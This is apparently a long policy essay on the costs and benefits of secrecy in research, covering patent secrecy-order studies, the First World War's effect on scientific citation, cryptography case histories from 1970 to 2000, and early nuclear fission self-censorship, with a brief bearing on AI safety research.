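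A matched comparison tries to estimate the effect of secrecy by comparing each secret invention with open ones that are similar in recorded traits such as field and filing date. If the two groups would have done equally well without secrecy, any later gap between them is the effect of secrecy.

The weakness of this comparison is that it relies on incomplete records. A reviewer who read the whole application might have seen promise that its date and class don't show. If so, the secret inventions were more promising than the ones they were compared with, and the comparison understates the damage. It could also overstate the damage, for example if officials restricted a line of work just as civilian interest in it was fading.

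### The wartime programme

The patent office put about one in 25 wartime applications under secrecy, compared with about one in 4,700 in fiscal 2025. The wartime rate was much higher in some fields. Among applications that eventually became patents, the yearly share under secrecy peaked at 71% in cryptography, 62% in synthetic rubber and 61% in radar. An order could be imposed if any one of four reviewing agencies recommended it, but all four had to agree to lift it, so most orders lasted until the general release of November 1945.

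Gross searched the archives of three agencies and identified 8,475 of the roughly 11,200 secret applications, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. He left out patents from the atomic bomb project, which mostly stayed secret after 1945. The archives also listed about 19,000 applications that officials had reviewed but not restricted. These make a better comparison group than ordinary patents, because an examiner had flagged them as relevant to defence. But officials had judged them less sensitive than the ones they restricted, so the two groups were not fully comparable.

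His solution was to compare inventions kept secret for longer and shorter periods. Since most orders ended at about the same time, an invention from 1940 could spend five years under secrecy and one from the spring of 1945 only a few months. If officials applied the same standard throughout the war, secret patents from both years should have had the same built-in advantage over open patents of their own year. A smaller advantage for the earlier ones would suggest that the longer secrecy had reduced it.

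| Year of application | Extra wait for a patent because of secrecy (years) | Secret patents' chance of ever receiving a citation, compared with reviewed but open patents (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.5 | −6.5 |
| 1941 | 2.3 | −3.9 |
| 1942 | 1.3 | −1.7 |
| 1943 | 0.8 | +2.1 |
| 1944 | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| 1945 | 0.2 | +6.4 |

For each year after 1940, the last column shows Gross's estimate for 1940 plus his estimate of how that year differed from it. The column covers only patents whose owners had no contract with the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which ran the government's wartime research. The difference between 1940 and 1945 is 13 percentage points, or about 15% of the average patent's 86% chance of receiving a citation. The estimates for the years in between are noisy, and only 1943 and 1945 differ clearly from 1940.

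The shortfall in citations came mostly from inventions made three or four years later, and then faded. Gross takes this to mean that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on work but did not make people forget the inventions permanently. An earlier version of the study, *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (Gross 2019), estimated that a secret patent from 1945 received half of its eventual citations two years sooner than one from 1940.

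The method depends on officials not having become choosier as the war went on, because otherwise the later secret patents would have been better to begin with. Officials restricted about 25% of the applications they reviewed in 1941 and 40% in 1945, so their standard seems, if anything, to have loosened. Gross also looked at how often owners cited their own earlier patents, since a secrecy order doesn't stop an inventor from learning from his own work. These citations showed no effect. If the later inventions had simply been better, their owners should have cited them more too.

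A bigger reason for caution is that the study found no effect among OSRD contractors or across all patents combined. A pattern that appears only in a subgroup is usually weaker evidence, because anyone who tests enough subgroups will find one by chance. But there was good reason to expect this split, since contractors could get permission to share secret inventions with other firms doing war work, while inventors outside that network usually had nobody to share with. The study is therefore decent evidence that secrecy harmed follow-on work where it cut off communication, but not that every secrecy order did.

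### What the affected companies did

Gross also compared patent owners' activity before and after the war. Compared with owners who had almost no secret applications, owners whose wartime applications in a field had all been made secret were 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in 1946–50, after accounting for their pre-war patenting. The gap was still about 25 points in 1956–60. For owners with fewer than 20 patents before the war, it was 67 points in 1946–50, but that figure is less certain because these owners may already have been leaving the affected fields in the late 1930s.

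Patent records cannot show whether these owners stopped inventing or just stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks many cut back on research, because it is usually large companies that switch from patents to trade secrets, and here the small ones reacted most. This evidence is suggestive at best. Applying had certainly become riskier. National Cash Register, for example, stood to lose its British patent rights unless it pursued an application that the American secrecy order forbade it to pursue.

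Officials had expected some of this. At the August 1945 meeting that planned the general release, participants warned that a peacetime programme could drive invention underground. According to Gross's 2019 version, they also worried that the military would suffer, because civilians who could not use new radio and radar equipment could not work out its "bugs" before the armed forces needed it.

Gross tested whether secrecy kept products off the market by searching the catalogues of Du Pont, then the largest American chemical manufacturer, for chemical terms that had first appeared in patent titles during the war. About one in ten of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in a typical catalogue, but almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions. By 1949 there was no significant difference between the two groups. This is evidence of a delay at one company,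 and customers may have had other products that worked as well.

The effect of secrecy on invention as a whole is unknown. The 2019 version reports that in the fields with the most secrecy orders, newcomers' share of patents fell by nearly 10% after the war and took almost a decade to recover. But total patenting in those fields grew quickly before and after the war, and there were no similar fields without secrecy to compare them with.

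### Whether the secrets held

Gross used new words to test whether secrecy slowed the spread of ideas. He found 1,143 words that first appeared in patent titles between July 1940 and June 1945, as "radar", "semiconductor" and "penicillin" did. Nearly 100 of them came from patents under secrecy. Compared with new words from open patents, the use of these words in books and in the text of other patents did not rise above its pre-war level until 1945. It jumped that year and stayed higher for at least ten years.

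The timing suggests that the technology stayed out of print until the release. This can't be attributed to the secrecy orders alone, because the government was also classifying its own work and controlling information in other ways. The study supports the claim that the technology was kept from the public, but it can't show whether it was also kept from the enemy, because books and patents don't record what foreign spies learned.

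The release in 1945 did not immediately undo the delay secrecy had caused. In the 2019 version, Gross found that new words from secret patents spread more slowly through later patent titles than those from open patents, and took more than 20 years to catch up.

### Secrecy orders in peacetime

de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, examined orders under the Invention Secrecy Act. They found 2,542 patents from applications filed between 1982 and 2000 that had once been under secrecy. Nobody outside can cite an invention while it is secret, so they could not simply count citations to the secret patents during that time. They counted citations to the older, published patents that the secret inventions had built on.

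Suppose two similar antenna patents came out in 1980. In 1988 one company improves the first antenna and another improves the second, but only the first improvement receives a secrecy order. If improvements usually prompt more improvements, work on the first antenna should slow down. The first antenna's 1980 patent is still public, so the slowdown would show up as fewer new citations to it.

De Rassenfosse and colleagues first paired each secret patent with open patents of the same class and filing year, handled by examiners who had also seen secret applications. They then took the older patents that each group cited and matched them on class, year, whether the owner was American or foreign, and the exact number of citations up to the year of the secrecy order. Matching on citations was their main answer to the selection problem, since it meant that the two lines of work had looked equally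 promising until one was made secret. Keeping only orders that lasted at least three years left 505 older patents cited by secret patents, and 1,244 matches.

During the secrecy period, the 505 patents received on average 1.35 fewer citations each than their matches. The study reports this as a 41% reduction, measured against the whole-sample average of 3.31, but it is about 36% of the matches' own average of 3.72. A different statistical model, designed for counts, gave a 29% reduction, while stricter matching, which required the secret and open patents to share at least one cited source, gave 50%. When the count continued for five years after publication, the main estimate rose from 41% to 45%, so lifting the orders did not bring back the missing follow-on work.

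Orders that lasted less than a year had no detectable effect, as we should expect if secrecy caused the reduction. Until late 2000, the patent office published an application only when it granted the patent, typically after about two years, so a short order hid nothing that would otherwise have been public. If the reduction had occurred because the secret inventions belonged to declining lines of work, it should have appeared under short orders too.

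Citations could also fall because companies with military ties kept inventing but stopped patenting, or received secrecy orders of their own. To check this, de Rassenfosse and colleagues analysed defence contractors separately. Citations from contractors fell by 0.60 on an average of 2.20, while those from other organisations fell by 0.90 on an average of 1.26. The reduction was larger among organisations with less reason to know about or fear secrecy orders, which makes a real loss of invention more likely. There was also no clear effect within 500 kilometres of the older patent's owner, but a significant one farther away. Inventors who live near each other often share know-how without publishing it, so publication matters more to distant ones.

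This study fills a gap in the wartime evidence. Patents did not list their references until February 1947, so Gross could not see citations made while the wartime orders were in force. But the orders in the later study lasted only about four years on average, and most orders in force today are more than ten years old. The harm from keeping an invention secret for decades could be quite different.

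### When scientists lost access to each other's papers

Patents are a small part of how scientists learn from each other. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) studied what happened to research papers when the First World War divided the scientific world. Before the war, a leading German chemistry journal reached Harvard's library about 26 days after publication. By 1917 it took about 500 days. After the war, Allied scientists shut Germans and Austrians out of most international conferences, in a boycott that formally ended in 1926.

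Scientists' citations to recent work from the enemy side fell by about 85%, relative to work from their own country. This seems to have happened because scientists hadn't seen the newer work. Hostility was probably not the main reason, since citations to the enemy's pre-war papers did not fall in the same way.

Iaria and colleagues then compared fields that had relied on foreign research to different degrees. Before the war, 32% of American biochemists' citations to leading research were to work from the enemy side, mainly Germany, compared with 6% for American biologists. The study's estimates imply that the biochemists' output in top journals fell by 33% relative to the biologists'. They also imply that the output of Italian physicists, who had depended on enemy research more than almost anyone, fell by 55% relative to a field that relied only on research from home. These gaps had not closed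 by 1930, even though foreign journals were arriving almost normally again by 1927.

Selection bias is less of a concern here than with secrecy orders, because no official chose the most promising papers to withhold. The main concern is that the war disrupted research in other ways. The results held when Iaria and colleagues accounted for war deaths and fighting on a country's territory, and when they excluded chemists, who had done the most weapons work.

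These percentages can't be applied to secrecy orders, because a secrecy order hides one invention, while these scientists lost most of the recent research from several countries and the chance to meet the people who did it. But the study also found that losing the best work mattered most. Dependence on the most-cited 1% of foreign papers predicted a loss at least twice as large as dependence on the top 3%. If that holds more generally, an agency could do a lot of damage by suppressing only the few most important results.

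### Fields where people seldom patent

In fields where researchers publish papers and code, patent citations would miss most of the research and most of the harm that secrecy did. Gross's 2019 version cites evidence that inventors leave as much as 90% of inventions unpatented. It also cites a 1969 report that researchers got about 80% of the information they used from colleagues, through conferences, early drafts and conversation. The patent studies are still relevant to these fields because a secrecy order forbids conversation as well as publication, but neither study could separate the effect of withholding the document from the effect of preventing conversation.

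The finding that short secrecy orders did no harm is especially hard to apply to AI safety research, because it depended on a patent system in which open inventions also stayed unpublished for about two years. Where researchers normally release results within weeks, a six-month delay would hold back information that others would already have been using. The loss would be smaller if many groups were working on the same problem and one of them soon rediscovered the suppressed result, but none of these studies measured how quickly that happens.

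Citations also measure some kinds of value poorly. If a paper reveals a flaw in a cipher or an AI system, its main benefit may be that people repair the flaw or stop relying on the system, which they can do without filing a patent or writing another paper. Suppressing such a paper could do serious harm without visibly reducing follow-on research.

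## Case histories from cryptography, 1970 to 2000

In 1970 the NSA and its British counterpart, the Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), had cryptography almost to themselves. Over the next thirty years computers made codes useful to banks, companies and ordinary people, and academics took up the subject. Most of them published papers, which the Invention Secrecy Act does not cover. Officials who wanted to slow the academics down tried export law, research grants and personal appeals as well as secrecy orders.

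### An invention made twice

Until the 1970s, two people exchanging coded messages first had to share a secret key, for example by courier. James Ellis of GCHQ argued in two internal papers of 1970 that this step was unnecessary. He had no practical method, but his colleague Clifford Cocks found one in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson soon found another. The Aperiodical, a mathematics site, reports that GCHQ's director published both of Ellis's papers to accompany his 2016 speech at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

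Outside government, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the same idea in 1976, along with a way for two strangers to agree on a key over an open line. Ralph Merkle, then a student at Berkeley, had been working towards it independently. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found the method now called RSA, which is nearly the same as Cocks's.

Landau (1988), in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense*, explains how RSA works. The receiver picks two large prime numbers, keeps them secret, and publishes their product *n* and a second number *a*. The sender turns the message into a number, raises it to the power *a*, and sends the remainder after dividing by *n*. The receiver raises that remainder to another power, *x*, and divides by *n*, and the new remainder is the message. With the primes 3 and 11, *n* is 33, and *a* = 3 goes with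 *x* = 7. The message 4 becomes 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 31, and 31⁷ leaves a remainder of 4. Anyone who knows the primes can easily work out *x*. For everyone else, this seems to be about as hard as factoring *n*, which is very slow when the primes are large.

The dates of the British reports, which a textbook in O'Reilly's online library lists, give a rough measure of how far ahead GCHQ was.

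| Idea | Inside GCHQ | In public | GCHQ's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | About six years |
| RSA or a close relative | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | About four years |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | Williamson, 1974–76 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | Under three years |

GCHQ kept the work secret for another two decades, until 1997, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. Ellis died a few weeks before the disclosure. That December, GCHQ put online the first of six papers written between 1970 and 1987, and Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. The last twenty years of secrecy seem to have protected only the fact that GCHQ had made the discovery first.

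GCHQ also missed much of what the invention was good for. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, writes that the British did not see it as a way to manage keys and never thought of digital signatures, which let a receiver check who sent a message. He explains that people securing a military did not face the problems that were obvious to anyone securing business and personal communications. If outsiders had not rediscovered the method, the public would have lost those uses too, and nobody at GCHQ would have known what was lost.

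### The 1977 letter

In July 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) received a letter from a member, Joseph Meyer, warning that papers planned for a cryptography symposium could expose the speakers and the IEEE to prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that Meyer gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA. *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 1978) concluded that he had written on his own initiative.

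Hellman had already tried to stay out of the NSA's way, but its staff would not tell him which subjects to avoid. Stanford's lawyer thought publishing the work would be legal, but he advised Hellman to present the papers in place of his students because the university could more easily defend a professor. Hellman later recalled in SciLogs' *The Professor vs. the NSA* that he read the papers aloud while the students stood silently beside him, and that he asked the audience to treat the words as the students' own. The government did not prosecute anyone.

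The letter had some effect because nobody was certain what the export rules covered. In May 1978 the Justice Department gave the president's science adviser a legal opinion on them. Its lawyers concluded that the rules were unconstitutional where they imposed a prior restraint (a ban on speech before publication) on private scientists' cryptographic ideas. They thought a requirement to submit papers for review might be lawful if it had precise guidelines and proper safeguards.

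Researchers did not see this opinion for almost two years, until the House Committee on Government Operations made it public in February 1980. In the meantime, the government left scientists worrying about a rule that its own lawyers thought it could not enforce against them. Inman, the NSA's director, told the committee that he disagreed with the opinion and that it did not bind his agency. He remarked that both sides had simply hired lawyers to back views they already held.

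### The secrecy orders of 1978

In April 1978, a cipher device developed by the Wisconsin computer scientist George Davida came under a secrecy order. He first heard about the order in a telephone call, while several students waiting to see him listened in. He told the House Committee on Government Operations that a university was no place to keep secrets. The order required him to name the people who had received his technical report, but the department's secretary might have sent it to anyone who asked, and he had also put some of the material in a grant proposal. He worried that he would have to prove he had not leaked his own work.

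The university's chancellor appealed to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which had funded the research. A Milwaukee newspaper reported the order, the *New York Times* picked up the story, and the order ended in June. Inman called the order a bureaucratic error. He said that the material had already appeared in print and that the NSA had let middle managers approve secrecy orders without giving anyone a way to challenge them.

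The other order that April covered a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios, invented by Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle. This time the NSA's senior staff had considered the case and disagreed with each other. A reader quotes the agency's internal history in the comments on Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). The research and communications security directorates both opposed an order. One official, Howard Rosenblum, noted that the device used a well-known technique, spreading a signal over many frequencies (spread spectrum), and that it was "too late to try to close the door". The directorate that intercepted foreign messages wanted the order, and Inman decided to "err on the side of national security".

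Nicolai accused the NSA of planning to limit Americans' privacy, and he hired a lawyer and a public relations representative. The patent office lifted the order in October, and Nicolai and his partners received their patent in February 1980. Inman conceded that the NSA had helped the scrambler's sales a good deal, because customers could now assume that a device the agency had wanted to suppress was worth buying.

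Inman blamed the procedure in the first case, but the second suggests a deeper problem. One director overruled the NSA's own specialists in protecting communications, who had said that secrecy would achieve nothing, because he thought doubt should count in favour of secrecy. The agency later required a board of senior employees to agree before it requested an order. It also cut back its old orders, and by 1980 only seven were in force, six of them covering inventions from the 1930s.

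### The dispute over Adleman's grant

An agency that funds a scientist can influence the work without any power to ban it. In April 1977 two NSA officials visited the NSF and suggested that a presidential directive gave their agency control over all cryptographic work. The NSF's staff replied that they had looked into this two years earlier and found no directive covering research. One of the visitors said that they "would have to get a law passed". The NSF agreed to let the NSA comment on the technical quality of grant proposals. Three weeks later Cecil Corry, one of the visitors, wrote as if the NSF had also agreed to consider the proposals' effect on national security, which it had not.

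In August 1980 the NSF told Adleman that it would not fund parts of his latest proposal. When he asked why, an official called it an "interagency matter". Inman telephoned the next day and said that the NSA wanted to fund the work itself. Adleman refused because he feared that the NSA might later classify his results and cut off his money if he objected. The story reached the front page of the *New York Times*. Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, an article for mathematicians, compared the episode to the moment when physicists lost their freedom from government control at Los Alamos.

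Wallerstein gives a less flattering account of the NSA's motive than Inman gave in public. The agency had told the NSF that publishing the probable results of Adleman's and Rivest's proposals would seriously harm national security. The NSF approved Adleman's grant that December on the new condition that he report any result that might need classification and delay publication for up to 60 days while the government reviewed it. MIT objected to the same wording in Rivest's grant, partly because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA at the same time as to other experts. The two sides agreed on milder terms, and Rivest received his funding in September 1981.

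Both men kept their NSF funding, so Adleman's case is weak evidence that the NSA could stop research by controlling grants. It more strongly suggests that a funding agency will add conditions when another agency pressures it. The House Committee on Government Operations found no law, policy or regulation that supported the NSA's claims to authority over cryptographic research, and "no shred of evidence" that private ideas in the field were secret from birth.

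### Inman's appeal and the voluntary review

In October 1978, after 25 years of official silence, Inman gave the journal *Science* the first press interview by any NSA director. He followed it with a public speech in January 1979. He said the government's legal powers over civilian cryptography were "sparse", and that unrestricted publication would help foreign governments strengthen their codes. According to *Science*, he wanted authority like that of the Atomic Energy Commission over nuclear information.

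The restrictions Inman proposed were narrower than that comparison suggests, covering only a "central core" of critical information. The government would have to prove its case to a court, possibly one that could hear secret evidence, and compensate anyone who lost money. These terms were more generous to the researcher than the Invention Secrecy Act, under which no judge has to approve an order. But Inman could not publicly explain the harm he feared. He told Congress that documented cases existed and that only the intelligence committees could see them.

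In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a Public Cryptography Study Group to look for a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group first considered compulsory review but rejected it, partly because members could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. None of the academics had requested or received a security clearance. The group agreed to assume that some restraint was needed and recommended a trial of voluntary review.

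Under this scheme, authors would send manuscripts to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The agency would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes, cuts or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. The author could still ignore the result and publish.

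Davida, a member of the group, wrote the only dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems, and that a voluntary scheme might become compulsory. Unlike the NSA, he thought private companies' weakness against electronic spying threatened the country more than open research did, and that companies needed that research to protect themselves. A 1981 study for the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, raised a similar concern about the growing vulnerability of civilian communications.

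Sources disagree about how many papers the NSA had received by 1982, perhaps because their counts come from different months. *Regulating Contested Reality*, a history of American encryption rules published by Technology's Stories, gives 25, Landau gives 35 and Wallerstein gives about 46. Landau and Wallerstein agree that the NSA raised problems with only two, and Wallerstein adds that the authors and the agency settled both. The field was producing fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 in under two years would be about a quarter of its output or more.

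By January 1988, authors had submitted over 500 papers to the NSA for voluntary review. The agency would say only that it had asked for changes in "a small number", but Landau knew of at least one researcher who had left work unpublished at its request. Some computer scientists still thought the scheme had a chilling effect. Landau also saw that the NSA benefited even when it made no requests, because it could follow its competitors' work by reading their submissions. Davida had feared that the scheme would become compulsory, but it never did, and no law replaced it.

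The NSA worried most that a "blockbuster" paper containing a radical breakthrough would be published. A voluntary scheme was least reliable in that case, because a researcher with a breakthrough would have the most to gain from publishing quickly. We therefore can't infer from the scheme's record on 500 mostly harmless papers whether it would have stopped a blockbuster.

### From the Corson report to NSDD-189

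Wallerstein wrote his account as an appendix to a 1982 report by the National Academies, which advise the government on science. A panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, had studied whether open research was helping the Soviet Union build weapons. It concluded that the Soviet Union was acquiring a lot of Western technology, but that very little of it came from universities and scientific publications. The panel thought the United States would be safer staying ahead through open research than trying to hide its results.

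The panel would have allowed limited restrictions on university research only if the technology met four conditions. It had to be moving quickly from basic science to application, have direct military uses, and give the Soviet Union a significant near-term benefit. The United States also had to be its only source, unless the other countries that had it controlled it too. Public-key cryptography would have had trouble meeting the last condition.

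Wallerstein doubted that other fields could easily copy the cryptographers' scheme. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew each other. The NSA used cryptography itself, had the experts to judge papers, and rarely found one that worried it. In a larger field, an agency with less expertise would have far more trouble deciding which results were dangerous.

President Reagan turned much of the panel's thinking into policy on 21 September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Under the directive, the products of this research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, agencies should use classification, and should decide before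 awarding the money whether they are likely to need it. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, confirmed in 2001 that the policy still applied.

NSDD-189 protects researchers from informal restrictions, such as a grant officer's demand to see a paper in case it is sensitive. It gives less protection against the powers described in earlier sections, because it exempts restrictions in existing statutes, including the Invention Secrecy Act and the export laws. It is also only a president's instruction to his own agencies, so a later president can withdraw it without asking Congress.

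### The order on Shamir and his colleagues

In July 1986 Shamir, Uriel Feige and Amos Fiat, all at Israel's Weizmann Institute, applied for an American patent on a way to prove your identity without revealing your password. In a simplified version, you choose a secret number *s* and publish the remainder when *s*² is divided by a large number *n*, whose prime factors nobody knows. To identify yourself, you pick a random number *r* and send the remainder when *r*² is divided by *n*. The other side then asks for either *r* or *r* × *s* and checks your answer by squaring it.

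An impostor who guesses which question is coming can prepare an answer, but cannot answer both questions without knowing *s*. An impostor therefore fails each round half the time, and has less than a one in a million chance of passing 20 rounds. An eavesdropper sees only numbers that look random. Landau reports that the full method was about a hundred times faster than methods based on RSA, which made it practical for cards with a small chip.

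On 6 January 1987, three days before the six-month limit, the patent office imposed a secrecy order at the Army's request. The inventors had already given talks about the method in Israel, Europe and the United States, including one at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Berkeley, and had submitted a paper to a conference in New York. Shamir wrote to the conference organisers that the order required him to have every refereeing copy destroyed and to warn everyone who had seen one.

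The organisers told colleagues, some of whom called people they knew at the NSA, as did a reporter from the *New York Times*. The government withdrew the order within two days, officially because the inventors were not US citizens. Shamir received no official notice for another six weeks. Landau found that the patent office had sent the application to all the defence agencies because it mentioned "potential military applications". The Army's reviewers apparently did not know that the work was foreign or already public. Shamir later publicly thanked the NSA for its help behind the scenes.

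The NSA had spent the previous nine years getting to know the researchers and could quickly recognise a pointless order. The Army had no such contacts, but it had the same power to request secrecy, and the procedure did not require it to ask an expert first.

### A secret that held: differential cryptanalysis

The strongest example in favor of secrecy from this period is the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM designed and the US government adopted in 1977 for unclassified data. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds, partly by looking up values in tables called S-boxes. IBM and the NSA would not fully explain how they had chosen the tables, and critics suspected the agency of planting a weakness in them. A Senate committee reported that the NSA had "indirectly assisted" with the tables and persuaded IBM that a shorter key was sufficient, but had not tampered with the design.

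Around 1990 Shamir and Eli Biham published an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker arranges for someone to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, and studies how the encrypted versions differ. If certain differences turn up more often than chance would predict, they reveal information about the key. The attack worked very well against several other ciphers, including a Japanese one called FEAL. Against the full DES it needed about 2⁴⁷ chosen messages, or 140 trillion, which is too many to be practical. But small changes to the S-boxes made DES much easier to break.

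Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained in 1994 that his team had known about the attack by 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. The NSA also knew about the attack, and IBM agreed to keep the design criteria secret because publishing them would have revealed it, and it worked against many other ciphers.

Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for about 16 years, roughly four times as long as Cocks's lead over RSA. This secret did less harm than most because IBM and the NSA had built a defence into the standard cipher, DES, before anyone outside knew of the danger, so its users were safe from the attack. The NSA may have used the method to read foreign messages during that time, though it has not said so.

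The secrecy harmed people who designed or used other ciphers. FEAL, a cipher designed in the 1980s, was broken by an attack IBM had known about for a decade. The secrecy also led to years of suspicion about DES's S-boxes, which were sound, while its shortened key was a real weakness. In 1998 a private group built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. Secrecy worked as well as it did because a few people who knew about the attack also controlled the main product that needed protection from it. It would have protected far fewer people if many companies had been building their own ciphers.

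### Export controls in the 1990s

The State Department's arms export rules on encryption affected few people at first. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, American companies exported only $1.8 million worth of cryptographic devices in fiscal 1979, nearly all for keeping speech private. By the early 1990s ordinary software contained encryption, and the same rules applied to programs that millions of people might use.

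The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) records that officials also applied the rules to academic research presented at open scientific meetings inside the United States, because foreigners in the audience might learn from it. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of a printed book containing encryption programs but required a licence to export the same programs on a disk, even though anyone abroad could buy the book and type them in.

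From 1992, companies could easily export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about a trillion possible keys. In 1995 a French student found one such key in about eight days, using spare time on his institute's computers. Many American companies therefore had to sell this weak encryption to all their customers or maintain a separate version for export.

The US government wanted people to have strong encryption that officials could still read. On 16 April 1993 the White House announced a voluntary scheme for telephones containing a chip called Clipper. The government would hold copies of the keys for use in lawful wiretaps. The computing society ACM (1994) examined the scheme in a detailed report. Few people bought the telephones. In *Deciphering the Cryptography Debate* (1997), the economist Flamm described the quarrel between the government and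 the information industries as bitter and highly technical.

At the end of 1996, President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the State Department's weapons list to the Commerce Department's more lenient export list. Companies could then export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop ways for officials to recover keys. The government dropped most of the remaining limits in January 2000. Companies could then sell retail encryption of any strength to almost every country after a single technical review, and people could post the source code of free encryption programs online if they notified the government.

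Several pressures favored looser controls. Foreign companies were selling strong encryption, so the controls cost American firms sales without keeping the technology from anyone who wanted it. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* gives much of the credit to a sustained campaign by industry groups, privacy advocates and technical experts from across the political spectrum. Two academics, Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger, were also challenging the rules in court. By the late 1990s the NSA itself supported looser controls, according to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015). The agency's defensive side had begun working to make civilian networks safer, an interest Davida had accused the NSA of neglecting.

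Nobody has separated the effects of these pressures, and any two or three of them might have been enough to make the government give way. The controls probably delayed strong encryption in ordinary products, though they never kept the underlying ideas secret. The delay may have been useful to the agency that reads other countries' messages, which has not published an estimate of what it gained.

### Papers that nobody wrote

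Academic cryptography grew quickly throughout this period. The CRYPTO 81 programme, listed on the site rankdblp, included talks on tossing a coin by telephone and on the next two decades of the subject. In May 1987, about 300 computer scientists came to hear Shamir present his identity scheme, several times the number of researchers Wallerstein had counted in the whole field five years earlier. Not all of them were cryptographers, but the rise in papers sent to the NSA also suggests that the field was growing.

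That growth shows only that the government's efforts did not stop the field. The field could have grown faster without them, or publicity about them could have drawn people in, as publicity drew customers to Nicolai's scrambler. We can't check by comparison, as economists did with secret and open patents, because there is no similar field that the government left alone.

The famous cases also involve a small, unusual group of researchers who had people to intervene for them. Davida's chancellor wrote letters for him, Hellman had tenure and could speak for his students, and Shamir had friends who could call the NSA. A graduate student who read about Meyer's letter and chose a safer thesis topic would have left no record. Even formal orders could go unnoticed. Inman told Congress that the NSA had rescinded 62 secrecy orders in one recent year, but public histories of the period discuss only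 a handful of the agency's orders by name.

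## Case histories from nuclear, energy and biological research

In March 1934 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, applied for a British patent on the nuclear chain reaction. He thought an atom struck by a neutron might release two or more neutrons, which would strike other atoms and release more. He saw that this could make an explosive and did not want Germany to read about it. British law let an inventor keep a patent secret by assigning it to one of the armed services, so he offered the patent to the War Office, which saw no reason for secrecy. The Admiralty accepted it in 1936, and it stayed secret until 1949.

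The secrecy protected very little. Szilard did not know of any element that would sustain the reaction, so a German reader of the patent would have learned to look for such an element but not which one it was. In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, split the uranium atom. Within weeks, physicists in several countries who had not seen the patent began looking for a chain reaction.

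### The fission papers of 1939 and 1940

In February 1939 Szilard, by then at Columbia University in New York, started asking other physicists to hold back their results on fission. Most of the Americans and British were willing, according to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* (Quist, 2002), a history written for US classification officials. They would send papers to a journal as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but ask the editor to delay printing them. The plan failed that year because some Americans disagreed and Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris never joined. In April Joliot's team published evidence that each fission released several neutrons. The same month, physicists in Göttingen and Hamburg wrote to German ministries about the uses of nuclear energy.

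Szilard tried again in 1940 and began by withholding a paper of his own. A government committee on uranium had no interest in controlling information. In April an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves, since the government would do nothing. That June the physicist Gregory Breit set up a review committee under the National Research Council, a body of scientists. This committee sent sensitive papers only to a short list of researchers, and the journals would print them later with their original dates. Glenn Seaborg's group submitted its reports of the discovery of plutonium to the *Physical Review*, but the details came out only after the war, Bernstein recounts in *Secrets*. Enrico Fermi, who took part in the censorship, later remarked that secrecy "was started by physicists", not by generals.

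The best-known result that physicists withheld concerned graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium atoms. A good moderator must absorb very few neutrons. Measurements at Columbia in early 1940 showed that pure graphite would work, and the Americans built their reactors with it. Walther Bothe measured graphite in Heidelberg and found that it absorbed too many neutrons. The German project turned to heavy water, which was scarce, and never had enough for its key experiments.

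Quist concludes that German efforts "might have been significantly different" if the Germans had known the American figure. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of how the US could restrict dangerous AI, quotes this passage when it discusses classifying AI research. The story therefore has some influence today, so it matters how much of it is true.

Bothe's sample was probably impure, and traces of boron are enough to spoil graphite as a moderator. Secrecy did not cause the German mistake, but it removed a likely correction. German physicists still received the *Physical Review* in 1940, and a much lower figure from Fermi's group would have given them a strong reason to check Bothe's.

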